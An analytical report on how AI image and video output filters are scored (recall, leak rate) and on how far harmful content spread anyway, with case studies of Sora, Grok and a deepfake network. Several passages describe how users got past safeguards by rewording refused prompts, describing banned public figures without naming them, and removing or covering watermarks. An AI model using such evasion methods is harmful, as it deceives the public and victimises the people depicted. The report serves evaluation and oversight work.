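# Measuring the harm that AI output monitors prevent when harmful content spreads virally

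## What output monitors do and how their accuracy is scored

An output monitor is an automated check on what an AI system produces, whether text, images, video or the actions of an AI agent. Companies run output monitors to catch material that breaks the law or their own rules, such as instructions for making weapons or sexual images of real people made without their consent. An output filter checks an output before the user receives it and can withhold it. A deployment monitor reviews outputs or actions during or after use, and its findings can lead to steps such as removing a post or suspending an account. Evaluators usually score both by recall, the share of harmful items caught.

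### From request to removal

Suppose a user gives an image generator a photograph of a former colleague and asks for a realistic nude picture of her. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), which explains the model's risks and safeguards, describes three checks the developer uses for such requests. First, classifiers, which are programs trained to sort items into categories, scan the request, and the system refuses it if it seems to break policy. If the request passes, a second model that handles both text and images checks the wording and the uploaded photograph, and can stop the generation. The same model then checks the generated image before the user sees it.

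Only the last of these checks is strictly an output filter, since the earlier ones examine the request. But when OpenAI calculates combined recall, it counts a violating image as caught if either the prompt check or the image check flagged it.

If the user words the request obliquely and the filter lets the picture through, the developer loses most of its control over the file. The file may still carry marks of its origin. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists two: C2PA metadata, an industry-standard record attached to the file, and SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. These marks help people establish later where a picture came from, but they don't stop anyone from posting it. The developer can also run a deployment monitor over past conversations. OpenAI does this for biological misuse, using automated detection and human reviewers, and suspends some accounts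 where it finds a pattern. A suspension may prevent the user from making another image, but it doesn't remove the one the user already has.

A company that builds an app on another developer's model may add its own filter, and OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free one for that purpose.

When the user posts the picture on a social platform, a second company starts its own moderation process. *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, gives a simplified account of this process, based partly on discussions with six services, including Facebook, YouTube and Reddit. The platform first compares the upload with a database of known violating items, typically using hashes, which are digital fingerprints that let a computer recognize a copy. The colleague's picture is new, so it matches nothing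 and is live within seconds.

People now see the picture, repost it, save it and upload copies. Meanwhile, one of the platform's classifiers may flag it, or a user may report it. If the classifier's confidence is high enough, some platforms remove the picture automatically, at times only seconds after publication. Otherwise it waits for a human moderator to review it. It may stay up in the meantime, though the platform may "demote" it, or show it less prominently. A moderator eventually confirms the violation and removes the post. The user can appeal, and the platform may penalize the account. If the platform adds the picture's hash to its database, it can block later copies at upload.

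For an AI-made image, then, the platform's classifier serves the same function as a deployment monitor, but the company running it did not make the image and usually cannot see the prompt behind it. Ofcom says that services design the overall system to limit views of violating content, but do not guarantee that nobody will encounter any.

Sometimes one company runs both the AI model and the platform where its output spreads. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) covers a video generator that OpenAI launched with an app and a social feed. OpenAI filtered videos at generation, applied stricter thresholds to material that surfaced in the feed, took reports from users and removed content that broke its rules. Unlike most developers, a company in that position can, in principle, follow an item the filter missed through to its last viewer.

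### Counting hits and misses

To score a monitor, an evaluator compares its verdicts with a trusted judgment of which items are harmful. The table shows this comparison with invented counts for 100,000 images, of which 1,000 are harmful.

| | Monitor flags it | Monitor lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful image | 900 (true positives) | 100 (false negatives) | 1,000 |
| Harmless image | 1,980 (false positives) | 97,020 (true negatives) | 99,000 |
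| Total | 2,880 | 97,120 | 100,000 |

Statisticians know this layout as a confusion matrix. "Positive" means only that the monitor flagged the item. A false negative is a miss, and a false positive is a wrongful flag, which becomes a wrongful block if the system acts on it. The usual measures are all ratios of these cells, and the glossary in Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) defines them in the standard way (CSEA stands for child sexual exploitation and abuse):

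- Recall is the number of true positives divided by all harmful items: 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. Each item counts once, whether ten people would have seen it or ten million.
- Precision is the number of true positives divided by everything the monitor flagged: 900 out of 2,880, or about 31%.
- The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by all harmless items: 1,980 out of 99,000, or 2%.

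Literal accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, here 97.9%. A monitor that never flags anything would score higher, at 99%, because it would be right about all 99,000 harmless images. For this reason, *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) rejects literal accuracy as a measure for moderation, where harmful items are rare.

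The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires providers to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation, and the European Commission expects these reports at least once a year. The Act does not define accuracy. Wei and his co-authors argue that regulators should interpret it as precision and recall, and they warn that platforms could otherwise pick whichever metric and test data make them look best. People commonly use "accuracy figures" for all measures of this kind, and the rest of this report does the same.

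Precision depends on the mix of harmful and harmless items. It is low in the table even though the monitor is fairly good, because harmless images outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate produces many false flags. On a test set with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless images, the same monitor would wrongly flag only 20, and its precision would be 98%. Test sets often contain a larger share of harmful material than live services do. When Ofcom consulted in December 2024 on how to test detection tools, it said that it might include a larger share in order to test the tools properly. Recall and the false positive rate do not depend on the mix, so they carry over from the test to live use as long as the test items resemble the live ones. That is a big assumption when the test consists of prompts that specialists wrote to defeat the system.

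All of these measures also depend on who decides what counts as harmful. In OpenAI's test of Images 2.0, an AI grader judged each image ten times, and the consensus determined the image's label. Recall was measured against those labels, so it leaves out any harmful image that the grader labeled harmless.

### Moving the threshold

Most monitors produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold at which the system acts. OpenAI's free moderation model returns a score for each category of harm and a yes-or-no flag, so an app builder can ignore the flag and set a different threshold.

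Suppose the counts in the table come from a threshold of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the operator raises it to 0.8, wrongful flags might fall from 1,980 to 198, but misses would rise from 100 to 300, and recall would drop to 70%. If the operator lowers it to 0.3, misses might fall to 40, for a recall of 96%, but wrongful flags would rise to 5,940. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 adds about nine wrongful flags for each additional harmful image caught, and lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 adds 66. These numbers are invented too, but this ratio commonly rises as the threshold falls, because the harmful items still uncaught at a low threshold are the ones that look most like harmless items.

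An evaluator can plot a monitor's recall against its false positive rate at every possible threshold, which produces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A published recall figure is a single point on this curve. It is hard to interpret without the false positive rate, since a monitor that flagged everything would reach 100% recall. OpenAI's Sora 2 card reports both the share of unsafe content blocked, which is recall, and the share of benign content not wrongly blocked, which is 100% minus the false positive rate. Readers can then see how much benign content the monitor wrongly blocks at that level of recall.

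Setting the threshold requires judging whose loss matters more. Wei and colleagues, describing platforms in terms of EU rights, treat each false positive as an interference with somebody's freedom of expression and each false negative as a failure to act against discriminatory content. A wrongful block by a developer's filter may do less harm, perhaps frustrating a user who then tries again, but a filter that blocks innocent requests often enough will drive people away. Human review can ease this tradeoff. In draft guidance on hash matching for intimate images, Ofcom advises services that tune the matching toward recall to send a larger proportion of matches to human moderators, who can remove false positives. However, review takes time, and on many platforms the picture stays up until somebody has looked at it.

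### Why accuracy is the usual yardstick

One reason accuracy figures are useful is that a developer can produce them before release, using only a set of test items with trusted labels. For Sora 2, OpenAI ran thousands of adversarial prompts through a "helpful-only" version of the video model, one without the usual training to refuse, to generate plenty of unsafe videos for testing the monitor. This did not require showing any of those videos to the public.

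Measuring recall on live traffic is much harder, because nobody has a list of the harmful content the monitor missed. At the rate in the table, reviewers would have to label 10,000 randomly chosen images to find about 100 harmful ones. Wei and his colleagues show that a platform can reduce this labeling by sorting posts into groups with a trained classifier and then sampling from each group, but the labeling still begins only after the content is published.

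Accuracy scores also let evaluators compare monitors. When two monitors take the same fixed test, any difference in their scores comes from the monitors themselves or from chance, and statistics can help tell which. For Images 2.5, OpenAI ran two new models and the older Images 2.0 on the same set of adversarial prompts and tested whether the differences in outcome were statistically significant. It rightly cautioned that the findings apply only to that test set and those configurations.

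Regulators also want comparability. Under the UK's Online Safety Act, Ofcom can require a service to use accredited technology against terrorism and child abuse material. Accreditation depends on the UK government's *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content*, published in September 2026. In the draft Ofcom issued that May, a tool needs at least 80 points out of 100 for its evaluation on the false positive rate and other performance metrics, and at least 40 for each of the other objectives. The points grade the evidence the developer submits, so a score of 80 does not mean 80% recall.

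Perhaps the most practical advantage of recall is that an evaluator can calculate it without knowing how far anything would have spread. The Trust & Safety Professional Association's guide *Metrics for Content Moderation* describes two ways to estimate the views that a removed item would have received. A platform can forecast them from historical data, though such forecasts tend to be volatile and inaccurate, or it can rerun its recommendation system as though no moderation had happened, which is more accurate but often complex and expensive. A developer usually has neither the viewing data nor the recommendation system, and an image that its filter blocked has no views to count.

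Counting views can also make the best catches look the least important, because an item that a platform catches early has few views. And TSPA points out that views are a poor guide to harms such as human trafficking, where offenders try to avoid a wide audience. Counting cases may well be the better method for such offenses.

### The question that recall leaves open

The fake picture of the colleague is different because the injury to her grows as more people see it. The same is true of much of the material that spreads on social platforms. For this kind of harm, the share of items caught can differ from the share of harm prevented. The monitor in the table catches 90% of the harmful images. It prevents 90% of the harm if the 100 images it missed draw, on average, the same audience that the 900 it caught would have drawn, and if it stopped each of those 900 before anyone saw it.

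Real conditions can break that match in three ways. A few items collect most of the views, so one miss can outweigh hundreds of catches. Monitors that act after publication act with a delay, during which part of the audience sees the item. Monitors may also miss widely spread items more often, if the features that hide an item from the monitor also help it spread.

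## What AI image and video filters report, and what spread afterwards

OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, dated September 8, 2026, gives leak rates (harmful outputs that get through per request) for two versions of the image generator, Sunburst and Flare. Sunburst let a violating image through on 1.09% of test prompts and Flare on 1.41%, compared with 1.64% for the older Images 2.0 on the same prompts. OpenAI launched a successor, Images 2.6, on November 4 and lists a separate card for it on its *Deployment safety* page, so these scores no longer describe the company's latest model.

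### Reading the Images 2.5 scores

For this test, OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce violating images in every category it tracks. Each prompt had one of three outcomes: the model made a safe image, the safeguards blocked the generation, or a violating image got through. The last column of the table is calculated from OpenAI's figures.

| Model | Safe image | Blocked | Violating image got through | Blocked, as a share of blocked plus got through |
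|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 95.3% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% | 93.2% |
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% | 93.4% |

The last column approximates recall but probably overestimates it slightly, because OpenAI counts any prompt that the safeguards stopped as "blocked", and some of those prompts might have led to a harmless image. Flare and Images 2.0 have nearly the same share in this column, but Flare has the lower leak rate because it responded to more of the prompts with a safe image, which left less for the filter to catch. None of the differences in leak rate between the new models and the old one is statistically significant.

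The results behind these averages also differ widely by category. On sexual prompts, Sunburst produced a safe image only 10.4% of the time. The safeguards blocked 89.1% and 0.52% got through, so they stopped more than 99% of the cases where the model did not produce a safe image. On prompts about violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, the model produced a safe image 86.9% of the time. The safeguards blocked 10.2% and 2.86% got through, so they stopped only about 78% of such cases. The overall leak rate of 1.09% therefore depends partly on how many prompts of each kind OpenAI included.

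Some of the category scores rest on very few images. Neither version of Images 2.5 let any extremist image through, while Images 2.0 had a leak rate of 2.56% in that category. Those percentages could have come from a test with as few as 39 extremism prompts, in which a single leaked image is 2.56%. With 39 prompts, a system whose true leak rate was 7% would have about a 6% chance of a perfect score. The card for Images 2.5 gives only percentages, without counts, which makes this hard to notice.

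### When recall falls and the leak rate doesn't

The April 2026 card for Images 2.0 does give counts. OpenAI tested the model in its instant mode and in a "thinking" mode, which reasons and uses tools before making an image. Thinking mode produced so few violating images on the first run of 3,112 prompts that OpenAI ran the prompts again to collect enough to measure recall reliably.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
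|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images, as judged by the grader | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image check | 598 | 357 |
| Caught only by the prompt check | 60 | 49 |
| Caught by either check (combined recall) | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Leak rate | 0.87% | 0.84% |

The leak rates for thinking mode and instant mode are almost the same, at about 0.9% (27 out of 3,112) and 0.8% (58 out of 6,944). With counts this small, chance alone could explain the difference. The recall figures alone would make thinking mode look much less safe, because the filter misses 12.5% of violating images from thinking mode and only 3.9% of those from instant mode.

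The leak rate is the product of two numbers, the share of requests that yield a violating image and the share of those images that the filter misses:

leak rate = violating share × (1 − recall)

In instant mode, the model makes violating images 22.0% of the time and the filter misses 3.9% of them, so violating images get through about 0.9% of the time. In thinking mode, the figures are 6.7% and 12.5%, so violating images get through about 0.8% of the time. Thinking mode makes violating images about a third as often, but the filter misses about three times as large a share of them, so the two effects nearly cancel.

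OpenAI attributes the first effect to training the thinking model to turn adversarial requests into safe images instead of simply producing what the user asked for. The card does not explain why the filter then does worse on the remaining violations. A likely reason is that the model handles the blatant requests itself, so the images that still violate policy come from requests whose intent is harder to see. Consistent with this, the prompt check alone caught 77.2% of the violating images in instant mode but only 47.8% in thinking mode.

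An evaluator who wants to attach the same filter to a different generator should look at recall and check what kind of images it was measured on. The leak rate shows how often the complete product fails on these prompts. Judging a developer by recall alone can penalize them for training a safer model, as it would here.

Comparing leak rates across cards can be misleading. Images 2.0 had a leak rate of about 0.9% in its own card and 1.64% when OpenAI retested it for the Images 2.5 card five months later. The retest used a different evaluation with different outcome categories, so the higher rate doesn't mean that the model got worse. Only the figures in the later card allow a comparison between Images 2.0 and 2.5.

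### From test prompts to real traffic

OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports usage of 4 billion images a week across ChatGPT, Codex (its coding product) and the interface for outside developers. Multiplying that total by a leak rate (at 1%, 40 million images a week) does not give a meaningful count of harmful images, because the leak rate applies to prompts designed to break the rules, and most users are making birthday cards or product shots. OpenAI warns in both Images cards that its test does not represent normal traffic.

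An estimate for live use also requires the share of real requests that resemble the test prompts. If that share is one in 1,000, then 4 million of the weekly requests are attempts of this kind, and at Sunburst's leak rate about 43,600 violating images get through. If it is one in 100,000, about 436 do. Both shares are invented, and the cards contain no figure that would help a reader choose between them, so only a developer with access to its own traffic could do so.

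Adversarial prompts still show which categories the filters handle poorly, whether an update made filtering worse, and how the prompt and image checks complement each other. A random sample of ordinary requests would contain too few violations to show any of this.

The scores give little information about how bad the leaked images were. Among the 27 that the filter missed in instant mode, one might be a drawing with too much blood and another a convincing sexual fake of a real woman, but each adds one to the count. For biological misuse, where a single accurate diagram could matter a great deal, OpenAI built a separate test set of 772 images for the Images 2.0 card, but it reported only that recall and precision were "comparable" to those of its text-based safeguards. OpenAI says it has moved toward evaluating "real harmful-output risk", which may well have changed which images it treats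 as violations, but the published tables still count each image once.

Tests also don't measure reach, because nobody posts the test images. To learn how far material spreads once it gets past a filter, an evaluator has to look at what users did with a generator after its release.

### What the Sora 2 card measured

That comparison is possible for OpenAI's video generator, Sora 2, because the company published recall by category at the model's launch on September 30, 2025, and journalists began documenting Sora videos on other platforms within weeks. The table lists OpenAI's reported scores for output-stage checks, from highest to lowest recall.

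| Category | Unsafe videos blocked (recall) | Benign videos not wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 94.60% |
| Adult nudity or sexual content, with a real person's likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 99.11% |
| Adult nudity or sexual content, without a real person's likeness | 96.04% | 96.20% |
| Political persuasion that breaks policy | 95.52% | 98.67% |
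| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 97.00% |

The filter let through 4.9% of the violent videos and 0.3% of the self-harm videos, a ratio of about 16 to 1, even though the recall figures, 95% and 99.7%, differ by less than five percentage points. Self-harm also has the highest rate of wrongful blocks, at 5.4%. This pattern would be expected if OpenAI had set a lower threshold for self-harm, but the card doesn't report the thresholds.

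A reader cannot work out a leak rate from this card. The test videos came from the helpful-only version of the model, so the results don't show how often the released model would make an unsafe video. Using the helpful-only version may also have raised the recall scores, because a model that complies with everything may produce more blatant violations, which are easier to detect. That would match the gap between the two modes of Images 2.0. On the other hand, the scores don't account for the system's prompt checks, which could have stopped some requests earlier.

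None of the six categories is deception, although the card lists "misuse of likeness and deceptive content" as a risk area and describes several safeguards, including blocking text prompts that request videos of public figures. According to the card, some deceptive content is "highly contextual and not easily detectable by classifiers", and marks of origin on the videos should help with such content.

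### What people made with Sora

In October 2025, two analysts at NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, tested how readily Sora would make videos of false news. *OpenAI's Sora* (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025) reports that they asked for a video of each of 20 false claims that had recently spread online. They left out claims about named public officials because OpenAI had said Sora would decline those. If Sora refused a request, they reworded it up to twice, for instance by asking for a news report on the claim or by changing "ICE agent" to "immigration official" (ICE is the US immigration enforcement agency).

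Sora made videos for 11 of the 20 claims on the first attempt and for 16 after further attempts. One showed a Moldovan election official destroying ballots. Another showed a spokesperson for Coca-Cola, which does not sponsor the Super Bowl, announcing that the company would drop its sponsorship of the event. Sora refused the other four claims, two of which were about supposed harms from medicines, and the analysts could not tell why it refused those four and not the rest.

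NewsGuard's 80% success rate for false claims is compatible with OpenAI's recall above 95%, because most of NewsGuard's videos would fall outside the categories that OpenAI scored. NewsGuard's sample is also small, and its analysts chose it to probe one weakness. Their results do show how much a second or third attempt can matter, which a leak rate per request does not measure. Images 2.5 Sunburst has a leak rate of 1.09% per request. If requests were independent, a user who made 100 of them would have about a two-in-three chance of getting at least one violating image. Real attempts are not independent, since users learn from refusals and developers can suspend persistent offenders, but a patient user can still have a high success rate when the leak rate per request is low.

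The clearest example of what happened next is a fake video on Facebook, described in 404 Media's *AI-Generated Sora Videos of ICE Raids Are Wildly Viral on Facebook*, in which an immigration officer leads a man in a Walmart vest toward a bus. By the time of the article, it had 4 million views and 2,200 shares. The officer's badge reads "POICE", and a colleague's legs pass through each other as he walks. Some commenters pointed out these errors, while others discussed the raid as a real event. The account behind the video posted many similar clips, all with text covering the three places where Sora puts its watermark. The covered watermark positions, the style of the videos and 404 Media's success in making very similar ones are good evidence that they came from Sora, though weaker than confirmation from OpenAI would be.

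Covering the watermark with text was crude, and better methods were available. 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* reports tests of three standalone websites, all of which removed the watermark in seconds. But many viewers miss a watermark that is still there. Rubinson and Chomnalez identified three Sora videos that purported to show police detaining and pepper-spraying antifa protesters. The videos drew millions of views on X, Instagram and TikTok with the watermark visible, and many users seemed to take them for real footage.

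A December 2025 New York Times report, carried by the Malaysian newspaper The Star as *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready*, tried to measure how many people a fake had fooled. The fake was a Sora video on TikTok in which a woman appears to tell a television reporter about selling food stamps for cash, which would be a crime. The Times used AI tools to classify the comments and found that nearly two-thirds of more than 3,000 commenters responded as though the interview were real. People who comment may be more credulous or angrier than people who only watch, so the share among all viewers could be quite different. Fox News also treated a similar fake as real in an article it later removed.

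### Filter misses, permitted videos and copies

These cases involve three separate failures, and improving recall would fix only one of them.

A filter miss happens when a developer has banned something and built a check for it, but the check fails. Sora blocked NewsGuard's prompts that named Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. But on October 10, a request for "Ukraine's wartime chief" produced videos of a man who resembled him, in a military-style outfit, standing in front of a large villa. The same wording failed from several accounts on October 15 and 16, so OpenAI may have closed the gap. Prompts that described Donald Trump and Elon Musk without naming them also failed. Hany Farid, a specialist in manipulated images at the University of California, Berkeley, told 404 Media that users were getting around a block on Hitler by describing his hair, uniform and mustache. A recall test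 can measure this kind of failure if the test set contains such descriptions.

The raid video is harder to classify. OpenAI's rules prohibit misleading others through impersonation, scams or fraud, and a company spokesperson, Niko Felix, cited this rule when NewsGuard asked about its test videos. But the rule concerns what a person does with a video, and the filter checks only the video and the request. A staged arrest of people who don't exist could be a scene for a short film, but it becomes a deception when somebody posts it as news. As 404 Media describes it, the clip contains no nudity, gore or real person's likeness, so a filter could allow it and still perform perfectly in most or all of the categories that OpenAI scored.

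Recall doesn't measure this gap between what a policy covers and the harm people do, because it is calculated only from content in the tested categories. Suppose a filter catches 960 of 1,000 violating videos, for a recall of 96%, but passes all 500 equally harmful videos that users make outside its categories. It has then caught 960 of 1,500 harmful videos, or 64%, while its published recall is still 96%. (These numbers are invented, and nobody has good ones.) Before looking at any percentage, an evaluator should therefore compare the list of scored categories with the list of harms that worry the public, and note what is missing.

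Developers have a reasonable case for keeping the categories narrow. A filter that blocked every staged arrest or invented news broadcast would stop a good deal of deception, but it would also raise the false positive rate by blocking satire, drama and training films, and people who wanted to deceive could move to another generator. This argument is weaker for requests like NewsGuard's, which stated a specific falsehood that was already circulating. Checking requests against a list of known false claims could catch some of those while blocking little else.

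Copying is a separate problem, because OpenAI could remove a video from Sora's own feed but not from Facebook. One Sora video on TikTok appeared to show a street cook in India preparing rice with water from the gutter. It carried the watermark, and its creator said that it was AI-generated, but other accounts still shared it widely on X and Facebook with comments that treated it as real. According to the report in The Star, platforms sometimes add labels only after thousands or millions of people have watched a video. The Times found dozens of Sora videos on YouTube with no automatic label.

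The companies mostly responded by describing their safeguards or the limits of what they could do. Felix told Rubinson and Chomnalez, "We take action when we detect misuse", and listed the watermarks, the metadata and an internal search tool that can trace a video back to Sora. He did not address their question about how easily people can remove the watermark. OpenAI told the Times that it prohibits deceptive uses and that Sora was one of dozens of such tools, many with no safeguards. It said the problem needed "an ecosystem-wide effort". Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said it could not label every AI video and was working to improve. X and TikTok did not respond to the Times.

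OpenAI is right that no developer can control what happens to copies on other companies' platforms, but its answer does not address the earlier step, when its own tool generated the video. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (March 2026) says that human reviewers concentrated on "the highest-impact harms" in the feed. OpenAI therefore weighted at least its reviewers' time by harm, but it gave no figures. The company closed Sora on April 26, 2026, which stopped the app from producing new videos but did not stop the circulation of copies already posted elsewhere.

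### Grok and the counting of images

In the largest documented case, the image generator and the platform belonged to the same business, so copying to other companies' platforms cannot explain it. Grok, the AI model of Elon Musk's company xAI, works inside the social platform X. On December 29, 2025, X let users edit pictures with Grok in one click. Many used it to undress women in photographs or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly.

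The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million that Grok made on X between December 29 and January 8. It classed about 65% of the sample as sexualized, which it scaled up to an estimated total of about 3 million. The New York Times estimated at least 1.8 million. The gap is partly due to scope, since the Times covered nine days to CCDH's eleven and counted only images of women, while CCDH also included men and children. CCDH did not examine the prompts, so its total mixes altered photographs of real people with pictures that Grok made from text alone and cannot be used as a count of victims.

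On January 9, X limited image generation through Grok's replies to paying subscribers. On January 14, it announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Earlier in the month, X had said that it removes illegal material and suspends the accounts responsible, and that anyone who prompts Grok to make such material faces the same consequences as someone who uploads it.

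The dates suggest that policy mattered more than detection here. For more than two weeks, the service in practice allowed bikini edits of strangers' photographs. A filter could have caught nearly everything the existing rules banned and still passed a large share of what CCDH counted.

Both estimates count the images Grok produced, not views, so a picture that nobody opened counts as much as one that a victim's whole school saw. The 65% figure is the sexualized share of the images Grok made. It is not a leak rate, which would require the number of requests, or a measure of recall, which would require the number of images a filter stopped.

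### A network measured in views

*Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026), a November report by researchers in Canada, includes view counts for a deepfake network's videos, which the Grok estimates lack. It documents at least 293 accounts on TikTok and Instagram that posted 3,201 videos between August 7 and November 4. People played the videos 22.1 million times, with 82% of the plays on TikTok. Most of the videos were about Canada, and those about its trade war with the United States drew 71% of the views.

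The operators took clips of real influencers, added an AI-generated voice, and used AI to redraw the lips to match. In one case, they looped the first 21 seconds of an American creator's video about dating as a Christian, playing it forward and backward for 200 seconds while a new voice discussed tariffs and Alberta's referendum. They used one clip of another creator for six scripts. In one he says that Canada's economy is collapsing, and in another that the country is building a future beyond the United States.

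An output filter at any single developer would have had trouble catching these videos. The footage was real, the scripts often read like ordinary political commentary, and each step can use a different tool. There is no particular reason for a text model to refuse a request for a short speech about tariffs. The developer of a lip-syncing tool is better placed to block the video, if it checks whether the person in the clip has agreed.

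TikTok's label for AI-generated content appeared on only 4% of the videos built on real creators' footage, and none of the network's videos disclosed the use of AI. The 4% is in effect the label's recall, measured on live videos that the researchers had identified by other means. It is far below the scores that developers publish for their filters on their own test sets, although the label and the filters do different jobs. Meanwhile, the network went from posting two videos a day to 108, and Steel found all of its accounts still active on November 11.

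The network's videos averaged about 6,900 plays each, but videos telling a single invented story, about a "48-hour ultimatum" from Trump, drew 5.1 million plays, or 23% of the total. If a platform had blocked every video telling that story before anyone watched, it would have prevented nearly a quarter of the viewing, even if it had missed everything else the network posted.

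## Calculating harm prevented instead of items caught

Counting plays instead of videos showed how much one invented story mattered in Steel's deepfake network. An evaluator can similarly weight each harmful item by the harm it would do when assessing any output monitor. Harm prevented (H) is then the harm that the monitor's actions avoid, as a share of the harm that would have occurred without them.

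### The formula

Each harmful item needs three numbers.

- V is the harm the item would do if nobody acted on it. The simplest estimate is severity (the harm done by each view) times reach (the number of views, including views of copies).
- D is 1 if the monitor catches the item and 0 if it misses it.
- S is the remaining share, the part of the item's eventual harm still to come when the monitor acts. An output filter acts before anyone sees the item, so S is 1.

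The harm prevented on one item is V × D × S. Suppose a video would get 10,000 views, each doing the same harm, and a deployment monitor removes it after 6,000. Then S is 0.4, and the monitor has prevented 10,000 × 1 × 0.4 = 4,000 views' worth of harm. For a missed video, D is 0 and so is the product. H adds up these products and divides by the total harm at stake:

H = E[V·D·S] / E[V]

E[ ] means the average over all harmful items. Using averages gives the same answer as using totals, because the number of items cancels.

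Other fields use similar measures. *Ensemble of Example-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Decision Trees* (2015), a machine learning paper, scores an algorithm by its "savings", the cost without the algorithm minus the cost with it, divided by the cost without it. Savings also includes the cost of false positives. H leaves them out, so an evaluator has to report it alongside the false positive rate, as with recall. For social media, *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation* (Edelson, Kovba and colleagues, 2025) proposed "prevented dissemination", which uses a model's forecast of a post's future engagement to estimate how much of it a removal prevented. For a single removed post, prevented dissemination is S measured in engagement.

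The formula assumes that the monitor's action stops all the remaining harm. If demoting a post only halves its later views, the evaluator should halve S. If a platform removes the original but leaves its copies up, S should include only the views that the removal prevents.

### Separating recall, timing and luck

Recall is contained in H, and a little algebra brings it out. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive if one tends to be high where the other is high, and negative if one tends to be high where the other is low. Applied to V and D·S, this definition gives:

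E[V·D·S] = E[V] × E[D·S] + Cov(V, D·S)

Because D·S is zero for every missed item, its average over all items is recall times the average S of the items the monitor caught. Dividing through by E[V] gives:

H = recall × average S of caught items + Cov(V, D·S) / E[V]

The first term is the harm the monitor would prevent if an item's harmfulness were unrelated to whether or when the monitor caught it. Calculating it requires no information about individual audiences. The second term corrects for any relationship between harmfulness and detection. It is negative if the monitor tends to miss the most harmful items or catch them late, and positive if it tends to catch them more often or earlier than other items.

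### Four monitors on the same thousand outputs

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 harmful outputs that are equally severe per view. If no monitor blocked them, ten would get 900,000 views each, and the other 990 would share 1 million, or about 1,010 each. So 1% of the items would account for 90% of the 10 million total views. These numbers are invented, but views on social platforms are often spread very unevenly because popular items get shared and recommended further.

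| Monitor | Recall | Average S of caught items | Recall × average S | Covariance term | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts before release, misses at random | 95% | 1 | 95% | 0 on average | 95% on average |
| Acts before release, misses five of the big ten | 95% | 1 | 95% | −40.5 points | 54.5% |
| Acts before release, catches all of the big ten | 70% | 1 | 70% | +27 points | 97% |
| Acts after 60% of views, misses at random | 95% | 0.4 | 38% | 0 on average | 38% on average |

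The monitor in the second row misses 50 items, five of them big. It stops the other five big items, which would draw 4.5 million views, and 945 small ones, which would draw about 955,000, so it prevents about 5.45 million of the 10 million views. The monitor in the third row misses 300 items, but all of them are small and together they would draw only about 300,000 views. An evaluator who ranked these two monitors by recall would choose the one in the second row, even though the items it misses would draw about 15 times as many views.

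The 95% average in the first row is less reassuring than it looks, because no possible outcome is within four points of it. If the 50 misses are scattered at random, there is about a 40% chance that at least one falls on a big item. H is 99.5% if none does and 90.5% if one does, and each further big miss lowers H by another nine points.

How much H varies by chance depends on how unequal the items are. If each item has the same independent chance of being missed, H varies as much as it would with (sum of V)² / (sum of V²) equal-sized items, which is about 12 here. Even if a test on 1,000 items estimates recall to within a percentage point or two, the share of harm prevented on the next 1,000 still has a standard deviation of about six points.

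The monitor in the last row catches as many items as the one in the first row but prevents less than half as much harm, purely because of its delay. The table assumes that every caught item has the same S, which is rarely true of real monitors. When S varies, its average can mislead in the same way as recall. Suppose a monitor catches 940 of the small items before anyone sees them and all ten big ones after 80% of their views. Its recall is 95% and the average S of its catches is 0.99, yet H is only 27%. An evaluator who has the recall and a typical delay, but no data linking delay to audience, could easily mistake this for an excellent monitor.

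### When recall is enough

If S is 1 for every catch, recall and H agree when the misses are unrelated to how much harm the items would do, or when all the items would do equal harm. Otherwise they can match only by coincidence, for instance when a monitor acts late but happens to catch the items that would do the most harm.

An output filter meets the first condition by design. The second has to be tested empirically, and a recall score provides no evidence about it. On platforms, reviewing popular posts a second time could raise or lower the covariance term. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (Halevy, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of moderation techniques by Facebook researchers, explains that a platform may review posts again once they have drawn a lot of engagement, partly because comments from doubtful users help identify a hoax. This makes the platform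 more likely to catch popular items, which raises D where V is high. But the second review happens after the item has become popular, so S is lower for those items.

Even when misses are random, recall can be a poor guide to a single batch of items if the harm is concentrated enough. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues, 2025) tested this with simulated customers who might cancel a service. Missing a customer who was about to leave cost the company that customer's revenue, so two classifiers with the same number of hits and misses could have very different total costs. The researchers gave a few customers far more revenue than the rest, assigned predictions at random, and checked how well a score based on counts and average costs ranked the outcomes by true cost.

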